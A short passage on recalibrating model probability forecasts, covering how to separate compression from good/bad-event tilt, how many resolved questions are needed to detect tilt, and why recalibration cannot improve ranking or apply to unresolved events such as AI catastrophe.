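Compression can make a correction for tilt seem necessary when it isn't. The model in the earlier example gave 18% to rare disasters and 82% to common good outcomes. Setting *a* to 1.45, with no *b*, corrects these forecasts to the true 10% and 90%. So it makes sense to fit *a* and a shared *b* first, then check whether separate *b* values for good and bad events improve forecasts on new questions. If they don't, there is little evidence of tilt.

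Fitting separate values for good and bad events takes a lot of data. If good and bad events each happen about 10% of the time, detecting a 3-point tilt requires roughly 200 resolved questions of each kind. If they happen about half the time, it requires more than 500 of each. Someone also has to label the events as good or bad, which isn't always possible.

Recalibration can't make a forecaster better at telling which events are more likely. A shared correction with a positive *a* keeps the forecasts in the same order, so a model that rates a quiet border as riskier than a dangerous one will still do so afterwards. Fitting *a* and *b* also requires known outcomes. There are none for the AI catastrophe to which models give a 10% chance, and values fitted to elections and interest rates may not apply to it.
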